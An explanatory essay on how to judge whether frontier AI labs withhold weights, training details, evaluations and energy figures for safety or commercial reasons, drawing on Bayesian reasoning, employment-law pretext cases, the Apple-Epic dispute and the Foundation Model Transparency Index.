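# How to tell safety motives from commercial motives in AI labs' secrecy

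## What AI labs keep secret and the reasons they give

Frontier labs are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They sell access to their models and publish some of their research, but keep much secret, including how they built the models, what data they used and many of their safety test results. Companies in every industry keep similar secrets, and the law allows it. AI labs are unusual because they often also say that publication would be dangerous, since criminals, hostile states or careless developers could use the information.

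A lab's safety reason for secrecy may well be true, but withholding information from criminals also keeps it from competitors. A lab has a safety motive when it withholds something because it believes release would help cause harm, and a commercial motive when it does so because release would help rivals or reduce profit. In either case, an outsider usually sees only that the lab has withheld something. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside testers could publish, because they were concerned about trade secrets. Six weeks later, Mills's *Scoop* (2026), an exclusive for the news site Axios, reported that staff at the same two companies feared some unreleased models were too unsafe to release.

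### How publication gave way to secrecy

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for some months for fear of misuse. The decision caused a stir partly because AI researchers were used to sharing their work. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), developers of notable models in 2020 released the training code (the programs that produce a model) about as often as they withheld it, but by 2023 most withheld it. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 80 came without training code and 4 with open-source code, while 45 were available only through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model on the company's own machines. These counts come from a list that the research group Epoch AI picks by hand, so they describe prominent models and not the whole field. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method. *Real-World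 Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that leading companies and universities published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had toughened its internal review of papers and put a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive ones (Fortune, 2026). By late 2026, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, a summary of the Axios story, OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased systems far more capable than the ones on sale.

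### What labs withhold

It helps to look separately at each withheld item, meaning each specific thing a lab does not publish, because a good reason for hiding one can be a poor reason for hiding another. The table gives a rough estimate of what each kind of item would be worth in the wrong hands, commercially and otherwise.

| Withheld item | What a rival would gain | What someone who means harm would gain |
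|---|---|---|
| Weights: the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine what it does | The finished product, without the cost of training it | A copy to run out of the lab's sight, with the safeguards trained away |
| Architecture and training method: the model's design and the recipe for teaching it | Months of experiments that it need not repeat | Little, unless they have the chips and staff to train a large model, as a state may |
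| Training data | Knowledge of which sources are worth buying or collecting | Hints about the dangerous material a model has seen, and about where to plant corrupted text |
| Compute and energy figures: how much computing and electricity a model takes | A view of the lab's costs and plans | Next to nothing, though a state could gauge how large a programme it would need |
| Evaluation results: scores on tests of ability and safety | Weak points to exploit in sales, strong points to copy | A guide to which model would help most with, say, a cyberattack; the test questions can also hold dangerous detail |
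| Safety research | Methods that often make a model more reliable, and so easier to sell | Descriptions of safeguards, which can show how to get round them |
| Incidents: misuse, security breaches and failures of control | Arguments for winning over worried customers | A working recipe if the flaw is still open, little once the lab has fixed it |

A rival would gain something from every item in the table. Someone who means harm would gain a lot from the weights but hardly anything from energy figures, so safety is a much less plausible reason to withhold those figures than to withhold the weights. Yet *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025) reports that ten of the thirteen companies scored disclosed none of the key figures on energy, carbon or water.

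Whether an item is safe to publish depends on the level of detail as much as on the kind of item. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which scholars wrote at the request of the state's governor, argue that a developer can describe a model's risks in general terms without weakening security, especially if other models have already shown the same risks. Details of a specific vulnerability need more care, and the people who can fix it should hear about it first. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) grades disclosure on the same principle: for safety measures, the lowest level is a list of what the lab has put in place, and the highest includes direct access to the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. A lab that says "We cannot publish this safely" may therefore be right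 about the full item but wrong about a one-page summary.

Some labs publish their models' weights ("open weights"), which lets anyone run and modify the models. They may still hide the data, the computing budget and the risk assessments. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a far more open arrangement from Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. Roughly, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code, architecture designs and scaling curves (graphs of how performance grows with the resources spent), and could run any experiment that a researcher can run. No frontier lab is close to being this open.

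### Five motives for the same silence

A lab that declines to say how it trained a model may want to prevent misuse or theft, protect its profits or reputation, or avoid lawsuits. Its refusal would read much the same whatever the reason.

Misuse is the reason labs give most readily for secrecy, and it has some basis. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Such a result falls well short of proving that a model is dangerous, but it gives a lab an honest reason to keep the model's weights and the details of its safeguards from the public.

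Fear of theft is harder to classify as a safety or commercial motive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, reports that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier companies, and that there are probably many similar cases the public doesn't know about. If a spy copies a model's weights, a competitor may get a product that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a criminal or hostile state may get a powerful model without safeguards. The same security measures protect against both. Business Today reported that Anthropic told Axios it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of a recent model to strengthen security. A lab would delay whether it feared misuse of the model or the loss of its investment. A lab's statement that it has to guard against theft is informative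 only when the lab says who the thief would be and what the thief could do with the stolen item. For example, the theft of a budget forecast would hurt the lab's sales but wouldn't help anyone build a weapon.

The profit motive has the law behind it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* lists *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026)

 three conditions that information must meet to be a trade secret: it is not generally known, it brings its holder economic value because others do not know it, and the holder takes reasonable precautions to keep it secret. A lab that publishes its training recipe gives up the protection for good, so a lab that wants the protection has to behave secretively whatever it thinks about danger. Companies also stretch the term. Most simply assert trade secrecy, even where the information may not qualify, so the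 label alone does not show that a rival would profit.

Lawsuits give labs another reason for secrecy. Strauss and colleagues counted nearly 30 copyright suits against model developers by early 2025, and a published list of training data would help the plaintiffs. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to limit what they disclose about data, such as protecting intellectual property and model security, but add that silence can also conceal the use of copyrighted or unlicensed work. Strauss and colleagues go further and call the companies' opacity about deployed systems an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure. They infer this from incentives, since their own data are counts of published papers, which show what companies publish but not why.

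A lab can also withhold a single embarrassing paper to protect its reputation. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times the lab had held back work in which Google's models performed worse, as well as work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Concern for reputation explains the first decision well enough, but not the second. DeepMind may have withheld the work on OpenAI's models to avoid a public quarrel or, if its motive was safety, to avoid giving attackers a method.

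Seeking profit, avoiding lawsuits and protecting a reputation all count as commercial motives here, since each comes down to money. Preventing misuse is a safety motive. Preventing theft can be either.

### Three questions about a stated reason

Arguments about lab secrecy often go wrong because people confuse whether a lab believes its stated reason, whether that reason led to the decision, and whether it is correct. A lab might keep a training method secret and say that a hostile state could use it to build a dangerous model. Its managers may sincerely believe this but have decided months earlier to keep the method secret to protect their lead. Or they may have kept it secret because of this fear but be mistaken, because the state worked out the method long ago.

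A pretext is a stated reason that did not drive the decision. A lab can sincerely believe its pretext, so the word does not necessarily imply lying, though people tend to hear it that way. The pretext can even be correct, because publishing a method might be as dangerous as the lab says even if the lab would have kept it secret anyway. If a danger never materialises, that does not show that the lab invented it.

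Private messages and testimony help show whether a lab believes its stated reason for secrecy, past conduct helps show whether that reason decided the matter, and technical study helps show whether it is correct. On correctness, Bommasani and colleagues argue that the industry can still be more open without giving up security or trade secrets. For instance, publishing information that competitors already have does a developer little harm. If they are right, labs overstate the harm of disclosure, whether or not they are sincere.

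Nobody can yet settle whether the lab is right about some dangers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of loss-of-control risk (the risk that AI systems escape human direction) as in its early stages, with no settled way to measure it. People within a lab also disagree, so "the lab believes" refers to the view of whoever had the power to decide. Some of the employees in the Axios story want their companies to stop training new models altogether, and some fear that executives will put commercial interests ahead of safety.

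### When both motives are present

Most real decisions probably have mixed motives, so it is more useful to ask what the lab would do if one motive disappeared than to ask whether it acted for safety or profit. In the example of the secret training method, the commercial motive was necessary to the decision if the lab would publish once every competitor had the method and secrecy earned it nothing. The safety motive was necessary if the lab would publish the method if it were harmless but still valuable.

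A lab's safety motive and its commercial motive might each be enough by itself to make it keep a method secret. Defenders who say it would have kept quiet for safety's sake and accusers who say it would have kept quiet for money would then both be right. Or the lab might have published if it had only one of the motives, because only the two together outweighed the benefits of openness, such as attracting researchers who want to publish.

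No one can observe what a lab would have decided without one of its motives, but some decisions give partial evidence. DeepMind's six-month embargo fits a commercial motive better than a safety one, because a competitive advantage fades over that period while a recipe for harm would usually stay harmful. Safety could still be a reason, since a lab may also need some months to repair a flaw before describing it. Statements of intent are weaker evidence than conduct. Anthropic told Axios that it may slow or hold back releases even at a commercial cost. That claim concerns the case that matters, where safety and profit conflict, but its value as evidence depends on what Anthropic does when they conflict.

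### Safety institutes and outside evaluators

A lab can show a model or a document to selected outsiders without showing its competitors. These outsiders include safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They also include private and non-profit evaluators, such as the research organisation METR. Bommasani and colleagues distinguish testing by the developer, by contractors it hires, and by third parties, who have no commercial obligations to the developer and so can speak most freely. They also cite earlier research showing that companies discourage independent safety work by implicitly threatening to ban researchers who expose flaws. An embedded evaluator works inside the lab, with a desk, accounts and more internal access than most evaluators have.

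The dispute that Reuters uncovered is important because an evaluator can have full access but no right to publish. Such an evaluator can help the lab find a flaw but cannot tell the public about it. One compromise is to redact passages from the published report, which *Expanding External Access* suggests for sensitive information that is not core to the results. Readers can judge a redaction far better if the lab gives its reason, because a blacked-out passage looks the same whether it contained biological detail or a trade secret.

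## How to compare the safety and commercial explanations

A lab can nearly always give a safety reason for keeping something secret, and its critics can nearly always find a commercial one. To choose between them, an outsider needs to find something the lab would probably do under one explanation but probably not under the other. The outsider can start with one withheld item, write down what each explanation predicts about it, look for an observation on which the predictions differ, and then weigh that observation.

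The comparison has to be about a narrow piece of withheld information, such as GPT-4's parameter count (how many numbers the model learned in training). "OpenAI's secrecy" is too broad because it covers dozens of decisions, which different people made for different reasons. The date matters too, since OpenAI may have had one reason for hiding the count when it released the model in 2023 and another for still hiding it years later.

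It is best to write down each explanation's predictions before looking at the evidence, because people can make either explanation fit almost anything in hindsight. When a lab publishes a safety paper, its admirers see openness and its critics see marketing. If both groups would have predicted the paper, its publication gives neither group a reason to change its mind.

Most of the evidence people cite in these arguments fails at the third step. For example, both a worried lab and a lab using safety as a pretext would say that a model is too dangerous to release.

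### Weighing an observation

The likelihood ratio measures how much an observation should change someone's opinion. It is the probability of the observation if the safety explanation is true, divided by its probability if the commercial explanation is true. If the ratio is 1, the observation is equally likely under both explanations and is not evidence for either. A ratio above 1 favours the safety explanation, and a ratio below 1 favours the commercial one.

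To use the ratio, express the opinion held beforehand as odds and multiply:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The probabilities in this table are invented to show the arithmetic. Each row starts from a 50 percent chance that safety is the explanation.

| Observation | Probability if safety | Probability if commercial | Likelihood ratio | Chance of safety afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
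| The lab hides a parameter count | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 49 percent |
| The lab withholds a test set with no market value | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 78 percent |
| The lab publishes that test set | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.375 | 27 percent |

Almost any lab that wants to protect its lead would hide its model's parameter count, and so would most labs that fear others will copy a dangerous model. Hiding the count is therefore almost no evidence for one explanation over the other.

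The test set might be a list of questions about growing a dangerous virus, which the lab uses to check whether its model would help a novice. No customer would buy it, and rivals have their own tests. A lab that cares about misuse would probably keep it private, though it might judge the questions harmless enough to share. A lab that cares only about profit has little reason to hide it, but might do so out of habit or to save the staff time a release would take. If the chance of withholding is 0.70 for the first lab and 0.20 for the second, the ratio is 3.5, so even odds become 3.5 to 1 in favor of the safety explanation, a 78 percent chance (3.5 divided by 4.5). Since withholding the questions is evidence for the safety explanation, publishing them must be evidence against it, as the last row shows.

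The most doubtful number is the 0.20 probability that a purely commercial lab would withhold the set. Labs also keep test questions private so that future models don't learn the answers in training, and a purely commercial lab wants working tests too. If that raises the probability to 0.50, the ratio drops to 1.4 and the chance that the safety explanation is right drops to 58 percent. When two people disagree about a piece of evidence, it often helps to ask which of the two probabilities they disagree about.

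People may also start from different odds. With the original ratio of 3.5, someone who began with a 20 percent chance that the motive was safety should end at 47 percent, and someone who began at 80 percent should end at 93 percent. Both estimates rise, but the two people still disagree. The starting odds should depend on the item withheld, and be much higher for a model's weights than for its energy figures.

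This arithmetic assumes that only one motive drove the decision, but many decisions have mixed motives. A third explanation can cover cases in which either motive would have been enough. Suppose all three explanations start out equally likely. A lab with both motives would withhold the worthless test set about as often as a lab with only a safety motive, so the probability is again 0.70. After the observation, the chance that the motive was purely commercial falls from 33 percent to about 13 percent, and the other two explanations have about 44 percent each. The observation is good evidence that safety mattered, but it doesn't help distinguish a lab with only a safety motive from a lab with both.

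### Counting the same evidence twice

Several weak observations can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Suppose a lab announces that it is holding back a model for safety, its chief executive repeats the reason in an interview, and two newspapers quote him. Suppose also that the announcement alone has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the safety explanation, another invented number. Starting from even odds, someone who treats all four items as independent and gives each a ratio of 2 will get odds of 16 to 1, or a 94 percent probability that the motive is safety. But once the lab has settled on its message, the interview and the articles would follow whatever its motive was. Given the announcement, each has a ratio of about 1, so the odds should be about 2 to 1, or 67 percent.

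News reports often overlap in the same way. Fortune and Sherwood News both relayed the Financial Times's reporting on DeepMind's publication rules, and Business Today summarised a story by Axios. A reader who has read all five reports still has only two sets of facts. A former employee's sworn testimony and a budget the company never meant to publish would be much more independent of each other, because a press office is unlikely to have shaped both.

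A lab's motive for withholding one item is also only weak evidence of its motive for withholding another. The same lab might hide questions about viruses because they are dangerous and hide its energy use because it reveals costs. Someone who finds that the lab used a pretext for the energy figures should be somewhat more suspicious about the virus questions, since the same managers may have approved both decisions, but should still test the two explanations separately. Otherwise they might dismiss a sound warning about biology because of the energy pretext, or excuse everything else the lab hides because one warning was sincere.

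### How courts look for pretext

American courts have long experience of telling stated reasons from real ones, especially in employment cases. An employer accused of discrimination will usually give a lawful reason for its decision, and the worker rarely has a document that proves otherwise. In McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green (1973), a Black mechanic claimed that his former employer had refused to rehire him because of his race and civil rights activity, while the company cited his part in unlawful protests against it. The Supreme Court set out a framework for such cases, which OCWR (2017), the US Office of Congressional Workplace Rights, summarises in three steps. The worker presents enough evidence to make discrimination plausible, the employer gives a legitimate reason, and the worker can then try to prove that the reason was a pretext. The worker must show that pretext is more likely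 than not, or, in the terms used above, that its odds are better than even. Courts use the framework when a worker relies on circumstantial evidence, as the Tenth Circuit (2005), a federal appeals court, explained in a sex discrimination case.

This division of labour suits arguments about AI labs. A lab's safety reason deserves consideration but doesn't settle the matter. If the lab fails to prove its reason, that doesn't show the reason is false, because the accuser still has the burden of persuasion.

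The EEOC, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, lists facts that can support a finding that an employer punished a worker for complaining about discrimination. They include suspicious timing, shifting explanations and evidence of how the employer treated similar people. Employment lawyers often add departures from the employer's own policy, as the law firm Constangy does in *The erosion of McDonnell Douglas*, its advice to employers.

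Shifting explanations are suspicious because a real reason should not change after the decision. Zuckerman Spaeder's *Kiss Your Retaliation Suit Hello* describes a company that told a man it was eliminating his job, then said in court that it had dismissed him over his conduct towards women and doubts about his loyalty. The court found the change enough to support an inference of pretext and let his retaliation claim go to trial. But a company may add detail without changing its story. The Employer Handbook's *Shifting Reasons and Skipped Steps* discusses an employer that mentioned both a long lunch and a poor work ethic, which the court held were consistent reasons. By that standard, a lab that cites misuse in general and later names biological weapons has become more specific, while a lab that switches from misuse to theft after outsiders show that the information is harmless has changed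 its reason.

In McDonnell Douglas, the Supreme Court said it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white workers who took part in comparably serious acts. The equivalent for a lab would be two papers that are about equally dangerous, only one of which is commercially valuable. If the lab publishes the one without commercial value and withholds the other on safety grounds, danger does not explain the difference. Such pairs are hard to find, since outsiders seldom know how dangerous an unpublished paper is.

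If a lab discovers a danger the week after a rival copies its product, the timing is suspicious, but it may be a coincidence, or the rival's success may have alerted the lab to the danger. The timing is stronger evidence of a commercial motive if the lab had known about the danger for a year and said nothing until the rival's copy appeared.

If a lab promises to publish safety test results with every release and then omits them for one model, the omission deserves an explanation, but the reason may be innocent. The Employer Handbook reports that a court did not accept skipped disciplinary steps as proof of discrimination. The court also accepted that an employer may act on mistaken information, so long as discrimination isn't the motive. Similarly, a lab that overestimates a danger may still be acting out of concern for safety.

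The law also deals with mixed motives. Under the EEOC's guidance, the "but-for" standard is met if the employer would not have made the same decision without the unlawful motive, while the weaker "motivating factor" standard is met if that motive played a part. A critic who shows that a lab thought about profit has met only the weaker standard. To show that safety was a pretext, the critic needs evidence that the lab would have kept the secret even without a safety concern.

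Courts no longer rely on the framework as heavily as they did. Constangy says that a worker may now defeat an employer's request to end the case before trial without showing pretext, if the evidence as a whole points to discrimination. The signs of a lab's motives are also better weighed together than checked one by one. Unlike an employer that discriminates, however, a lab that gives a safety reason for keeping a trade secret has usually broken no law, though it may have misled people.

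### Apple's stated reasons and its internal documents

A dispute between Apple and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, shows how much internal documents can reveal about a company's motives. In 2021 a federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, ordered Apple to let app developers direct customers to payment options outside its App Store. Apple began allowing links in January 2024, but restricted their design and charged a 27 percent commission on the resulting purchases, compared with its usual 30 percent inside the store. At a hearing that May, the judge came to suspect that Apple had worked out its justification for these terms after setting them, and ordered it to hand over all its documents about the decision.

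According to Judge Smith's appeals court opinion in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (2025), the documents showed that Apple believed a discount of three percentage points was too small to persuade many developers to use links, because handling payments themselves would cost them more than that. Apple had also studied how many customers would give up on the way to an outside site, and calculated the point at which developers would lose more money by linking out than by staying with Apple's system.

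Apple said it based the commission on a study by the consulting firm Analysis Group. But the study was dated January 2024, and the record suggests that Apple picked the rate in July 2023. The consultants started work in the spring of 2023, so their early findings could in principle have influenced the choice. Gonzalez Rogers found that the study played no material part, called Apple's reliance on it a sham, and held the company in contempt in April 2025.

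One of Apple's restrictions resembles a lab's appeal to safety. Whenever customers followed a link, Apple showed them a screen warning that it was not responsible for the privacy or security of purchases on the web. The warning may have been accurate, but it also gave customers a reason to turn back.

Apple argued that choosing the best lawful option for its business was not bad faith. In December 2025, the appeals court upheld the findings of contempt and bad faith but sent the judge's complete ban on commissions back for revision. The Supreme Court then agreed to hear Apple's appeal, according to Reuters' *US Supreme Court to hear Apple's appeal of contempt in Epic Games*. The News International's *Apple vs Epic* reports that the justices will hear arguments on January 11, 2027, on whether a company can be in contempt for breaking the "spirit" of an order whose text did not ban its conduct.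 Apple has a serious argument on that point, because the 75-word order did not mention commissions, according to a summary by the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation. The Court could therefore overturn the contempt ruling without deciding whether Apple's stated reasons were its real ones.

Similar records from a lab would also be useful. If the lab withheld a model for safety, its files should show that the people who decided read test results or estimates of misuse before deciding. Revenue forecasts in the files would prove little, since a responsible company works out the cost of any choice. Files containing only forecasts, or safety analysis dated after the decision, would count more against the safety explanation. Outsiders rarely see such files without a lawsuit, an official investigation or a leak, so a lack of public files is not evidence for either explanation.

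### Companies that hide their results

Accounting researchers face a similar problem when companies hide financial results. Large American companies must report separately on their main lines of business, called segments, but managers have some freedom in drawing the boundaries and can hide one business by merging its figures with another's. If the business is very profitable, managers may fear that disclosing its results will lead rivals to move into it, which accountants call a proprietary cost. If it is doing badly, they may fear that shareholders will ask why they keep it. Accountants call this an agency cost because it arises when managers' interests differ from those of the owners.

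*Segment Profitability and the Proprietary and Agency Costs of Disclosure* (2007), by Philip Berger and Rebecca Hann, tests whether managers hide results because they fear rivals or scrutiny. Managers who fear rivals have reason to hide their most profitable businesses, while those who fear scrutiny have reason to hide their least profitable ones. After a change in American reporting rules, companies restated earlier results under new segments, and Berger and Hann compared the old and restated versions to see which businesses managers had been hiding. Managers had tended to hide businesses with unusually low profits, which fits the fear of scrutiny. The evidence for fear of rivals was mixed.

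Bens, Berger and Monahan (2011) studied the same problem in *Discretionary Disclosure in Financial Reporting*, using confidential Census Bureau data on individual plants. According to the working-paper version, they grouped each company's plants by industry and checked whether the company reported each group separately or folded it into a larger unit. They found signs of both motives in companies that reported several segments, but in companies that reported only one, they found no evidence that managers were avoiding scrutiny.

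These studies describe tendencies across many companies and cannot show why any particular company hid a business. There are too few frontier labs for the same statistics to work, but when information a lab has hidden comes to light, it can still be compared with what the lab published. For example, a court case or a new disclosure law might reveal a lab's unpublished test results. If the lab withheld them for safety, they should be its most dangerous results, whether or not they flattered the lab. The commercial motives lead to different expectations. If the lab feared rivals, the results should give away its best methods, and if it feared scrutiny, they should be embarrassing.

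### Five tests

The table lists five tests for a lab's stated reasons. The cost test checks for a costly signal, which is an act whose drawbacks would make it not worth imitating for someone who lacks the motive it is meant to show. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, counts public commitments as costly signals when the sender would lose something by breaking them.

| Test | If safety explains the secrecy | If commercial interest explains it | How the test can mislead |
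|---|---|---|---|
| **Item:** does the lab hide what is dangerous or what is valuable? | It hides dangerous items even if they are worthless to rivals, and publishes harmless ones even if they are valuable | It hides valuable items even if they are harmless, and takes less care over dangerous ones that are worth nothing to rivals | Many items are both dangerous and valuable, and some labs hide things out of habit |
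| **Confidence:** does the lab share the item with outsiders who don't compete with it? | It gives safety institutes and evaluators real access, and lets them publish what is safe | It limits access, or controls what evaluators can publish even when the information is harmless | Outsiders can leak, so a worried lab may also limit access |
| **Cost:** does the lab lose money by its secrecy or restraint? | It sometimes holds back when that costs it sales or its lead | It holds back only when that is cheap or profitable | Delay can also bring publicity, or hide a product that isn't ready |
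| **Profit:** do the lab's safety reasons change with its commercial position? | They change when the danger changes, for example after a new test result | They appear when a rival catches up and fade when secrecy stops paying | A more capable model often becomes more dangerous and more valuable at the same time |
| **Private statements:** does the lab give the same reason in messages, testimony and investor documents? | People at the lab discuss the danger in private, before the decision | They discuss rivals, revenue or lawsuits, and mention danger mainly in public | Investor documents focus on money whatever the motive, and lawsuits bring out only some of the messages |

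## What labs withhold, item by item

The item test is a way to tell whether a lab hides what is dangerous or what is valuable. It sorts the items a lab withholds into four boxes, based on how much harm someone could do with each one and how much publishing it would hurt the lab through lost sales, lawsuits or embarrassment.

| | Publishing it would cost the lab a lot | Publishing it would cost the lab little |
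|---|---|---|
| **Someone could do serious harm with it** | Weights of the strongest models and many details of their training. Both motives predict secrecy. | Questions that test whether a model can help someone grow a virus. Secrecy suggests a safety motive. |
| **No one could do much harm with it** | Training costs, sources of licensed data, comparisons that a rival's model won. Secrecy suggests a commercial motive. | Organisation charts, old version histories. Secrecy suggests habit, or that nobody had time. |

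Both safety and commercial motives would lead a lab to withhold the weights of its strongest model, so withholding them is little evidence for one motive over the other. A missing organisation chart is also weak evidence. The useful evidence is whether the lab withholds dangerous items that nobody would pay for, and harmless items that would cost it money to reveal.

The sorting, like the predictions, should come before looking at what the lab published. People will disagree about where some items belong, and it helps to find that out early.

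### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at four American universities compile an annual index that is the fullest record of what AI companies publish. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 developers of foundation models (general-purpose models of the kind frontier labs build) on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a specific disclosure, such as the size of the training data, and earns one point or none. Seven companies wrote their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six, including Anthropic's and xAI's, from public documents, and then let every company respond to its draft score.

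The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Google scored 41 and OpenAI 35. Wan and colleagues give two figures each for Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31), but both companies are in the middle of the ranking either way.

Companies scored lowest on the 34 indicators that cover how they built their models, including data, labour and computing. IBM earned all 34 points, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned three or fewer each.

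The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the drop exaggerates how much less companies disclose, because the researchers added 55 indicators, made some old ones stricter, and kept only nine the same. They also added companies they had not scored before. Still, seven of the nine companies scored in both years got lower scores in 2025. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35.

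The clearest evidence that labs are disclosing less comes from companies that stopped answering a question they had answered before. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Azure's role was already well known, and nobody could do harm with that information. OpenAI had begun to buy computing from other suppliers by then, so it may have been protecting its negotiations. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, published the energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The figures are very unlikely to have become dangerous in between.

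Low scores also partly reflect a lack of effort. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, and the response stage raised scores by almost ten points on average. One company that declined to take part said its team was too busy. A lab may therefore miss a point because it refused to disclose something or because nobody there took the time to.

### Harmless items that labs hide

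The next table takes some of the least disclosed items and gives the best safety reason for hiding each one.

| Item | Disclosure among the 13 companies | Best safety reason for hiding it | Other reasons for hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, carbon and water used in training | Ten disclosed nothing | A state could estimate the size of the training run | It reveals costs and invites criticism |
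| Pay and location of the people who produce training data | Few details from most companies | None | It invites criticism of working conditions |
| Instructions to those people | Few details from most companies | They may show which requests the model learns to refuse, and how | They are part of the training recipe |
| Amount of use | No detailed figures from anyone | None, if the figures are totals | It reveals market share |
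| Size of the training data | Five disclosed it | None | It gives rivals a clue to the method |
| Sources of licensed data | Only IBM disclosed them | Attackers could try to corrupt a source | It weakens the lab's position in price talks |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | No one disclosed it | None | It may show that test scores are too high |

Safety is no better a reason to withhold data workers' pay or usage totals than to withhold energy figures. Meta, one of the three companies that disclosed anything about environmental impact, estimated that training its Llama 4 models produced 1,999 tons of greenhouse gases. Detailed usage records need more care because they could expose private conversations. But Anthropic has published an analysis of a million conversations without identifying the people in them, so privacy doesn't rule out all disclosure.

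It is less clear why labs don't disclose how much their training data overlaps with test questions. If a model saw the questions during training, its scores will be too high, so a lab that wants to sell the model has a reason to keep quiet. But IBM, which disclosed almost everything else, didn't disclose overlap either. Perhaps most companies never measure it.

Companies also publish more about what their models can do than about what could go wrong. Twelve of the 13 disclosed test results for their model's abilities, but only four evaluated its risks before release and published the results at the time. Wan and colleagues point out that good ability scores help sell a model, while risk results could lead to lawsuits. This gap fits a commercial motive. However, two of the four were Anthropic and OpenAI, which are among the labs that say the most about danger. Their disclosures are consistent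 with real concern about misuse combined with an ordinary wish to protect their methods.

### The reasons companies gave

When the companies explained these gaps, they mostly gave commercial reasons. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said the information was proprietary and that it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon acknowledged 33 gaps, generally without giving a reason. Anthropic's answer is some evidence against the accusation that labs use safety as a cover for trade secrets, because a lab looking for a pretext could have cited danger here and Anthropic didn't.

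Google acknowledged 30 gaps and sometimes gave a specific reason. It said that details of its training data could help attackers corrupt the data, that the industry has no standard way to measure environmental impact, and that the total cost of a model is highly confidential. The first reason is plausible for withholding a list of websites, since an attacker could plant text on one of them, but it doesn't explain withholding the size of the data.

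Google argued that competitors could get an idea of its approach from the number of calculations used in training together with the number of parameters, especially if it also had to describe the model's architecture and data. It added that the figures "could help bad actors triangulate even more specifics of our approach".

The commercial half of the argument is convincing, because a rival who knew how much computing went into a model of a given size could estimate how efficiently Google trains. The security half needs more support. Like any detail of a training method, the figure is useful mainly to states and large companies, which would benefit as a competitor would, by copying Google's methods. So the security risk is real only if copying those methods would let someone build a dangerous model that they couldn't have built otherwise. Google put trade secrets first and described the security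 risk as related to them.

If the danger comes from combining several figures, Google could publish some of them and withhold the rest. But it earned only one of the nine points for computing and none of the four for basic information about the model.

Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about computing use for the models thought to have used the most. This doesn't help separate safety motives from commercial ones, because the biggest models tend to be both the most capable and the most expensive.

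Differences between companies are more informative. The four that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers. One likely reason is that a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know more about the model. If so, companies disclose more when their customers want it, as the commercial explanation predicts. But IBM is a poor guide to what a frontier lab could safely publish. It put the cost of its model at about $10 million, so it had much less to protect or fear.

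Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek published the weights of their flagship models but very little about their training data. Safety is an unlikely reason to withhold the data, since anyone who wants to misuse those models can already download them. Copyright suits are a more plausible reason, at least for Meta.

### Dangerous items that nobody would buy

The virus questions are the natural example of a dangerous item with no market value, but they are weaker evidence of a safety motive because a lab might also withhold them to keep test answers out of training data. Looking at organisations that handle similar material but don't sell AI models is one way to see what people would do because of the danger alone.

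SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, helped create the Virology Capabilities Test in 2025. The test has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories, and OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 percent of the expert virologists who took it. SecureBio and its partners published the results and described the method, but kept most of the questions private. They had no product to protect, so a frontier lab that does the same may not have a commercial motive. But they also had reason to keep the answers out of training data, so the example doesn't show whether they withheld the questions for that reason or because publishing them would be dangerous.

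The Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, provides a cleaner comparison. In 2025 Arc and its partners released Evo 2, a model that can analyse and generate DNA sequences. They published the weights, training code and training data, which frontier labs usually withhold. For safety reasons, they left out of the training data the genomes of viruses that infect organisms with complex cells, including humans, other animals and plants. Those genomes are already in public databases, so leaving them out limited what the model could do without hiding information from the public. Withholding only the part it considered dangerous is what one would expect of an organisation whose only motive for secrecy was safety.

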